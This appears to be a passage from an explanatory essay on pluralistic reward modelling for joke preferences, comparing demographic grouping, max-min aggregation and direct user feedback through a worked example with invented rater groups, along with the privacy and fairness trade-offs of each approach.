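Suppose that half of the 100 raters are women, and that 55% of the women and 25% of the men belong to group B. This would be a large gender difference by the standards of HaHackathon. A model that gave each gender its majority's favourite would tell women Y and men X. It would be right for 55% of women and 75% of men, or 65% overall, compared with 60% if it told everyone X. Accuracy would rise by five percentage points, but 45% of the women would get a joke they like less because of what other women enjoy.

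Xu and Jurgens call the underlying mistake an ecological fallacy, which means assuming that what is true of a group is true of each of its members. They add that a model with little data on a group may rely on stereotypes and so misrepresent the people it was supposed to include. Evidence that demographic labels improve predictions is mixed. Fleisig and colleagues describe research on hate speech in which race helped to predict people's judgements but gender and education did not. People's use of social media and their opinions about online abuse were much more informative. Similarly, the comedians a person watches may predict which jokes they find funny better than their age does.

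Grouping users by their past choices, as with the oogiri voters, avoids demographic labels, but the groups have to be the right size. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that small groups have too little data each, while large ones hide differences between their members. Even HaHackathon had too few ratings per joke to compare combinations of age and gender reliably. People may also not belong to any stable group, since the same person can prefer puns at one time of day and dark jokes at another.

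### Protecting the group that does worst

A reward model can also be designed to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. This approach, called max-min, selects the joke whose lowest group rating is highest. The lowest ratings are 1 for X, 2 for Y and 3 for Z, so it selects Z. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes earlier work in which a max-min reward kept the majority from overriding minority views.

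Choosing Z lowers the mean rating only slightly here, from 3.2 to 3.0. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) relates the choice to an old debate in political philosophy about whether a society should maximise average welfare or protect the people who are worst off. But Z is nobody's favourite, and alternating between X and Y would also give each group an average rating of 3, while everyone would love half the jokes they heard.

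Max-min can also give a lot of power to people who are hard to please. If a group C of five people rates X and Z as 1 and Y as 2, the lowest group rating is 1 for X and Z and 2 for Y, so max-min chooses Y. The 60 members of group A then get the joke they like least because five people dislike nearly everything. Adjusting for how each group uses the scale would help, but it would also hide cases where a group really does enjoy the jokes less.

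The result also depends on which groups the developers define, because max-min does not protect a minority they haven't identified. If they had not distinguished group B from group A, max-min would have used only the overall mean and chosen Y.

### Asking the user

The most direct remedy is to ask people what they like. Always choosing X is right for 60% of the 100 people. If each person were instead asked "X or Y?" once and answered wrongly 15% of the time, following their answers would be right for 85%. Asking three times and taking each person's majority answer would raise this to about 94%, if the errors were independent.

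Prediction is harder in real applications, because a system can't find out whether a person likes a joke without telling it. It has to rely on the person's ratings of other jokes, as Jester did with its ten gauge jokes. The 65% to 68% that Gultchin and colleagues achieved with funny words is a more realistic guide than 94%. A person's past choices are probably more useful than a description of the person, as they were in the card experiment by Winter and Lakhany.

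Asking people also lets them correct a wrong guess. A woman in group A who is given joke Y can say that she would prefer something else, which data about other women could not reveal.

The main objection is privacy. Even people's taste in funny words gave some clue to their gender and age, and a taste for jokes about illness, religion or sex could reveal more. Switching off jokes about death gives away less than rating a hundred jokes. If Lowmanstone and colleagues are right that people with few ratings get predictions about as good as anyone else's, a service may not need to collect much, though their study did not test this by deleting anyone's data.

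A developer who wants to serve a small community well needs many ratings from few people, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that this can be unfair if the community gets little in return. It is also harder to keep raters anonymous in such a small group.

Personal preferences are of little use when everyone gets the same joke, as in a magazine or a wedding speech. Somebody then has to choose between Y, which has the highest mean rating, X, which has the most votes, and Z, which no group dislikes. Xu and Jurgens found that most studies of fairness in this field report how much worse a model does for some groups but do not say what result would be fair. The gap is easy to measure in the invented crowd, where a model that always predicts X is right for 100% of group A and 0% of group B, but measuring it is not enough to decide which joke to tell.
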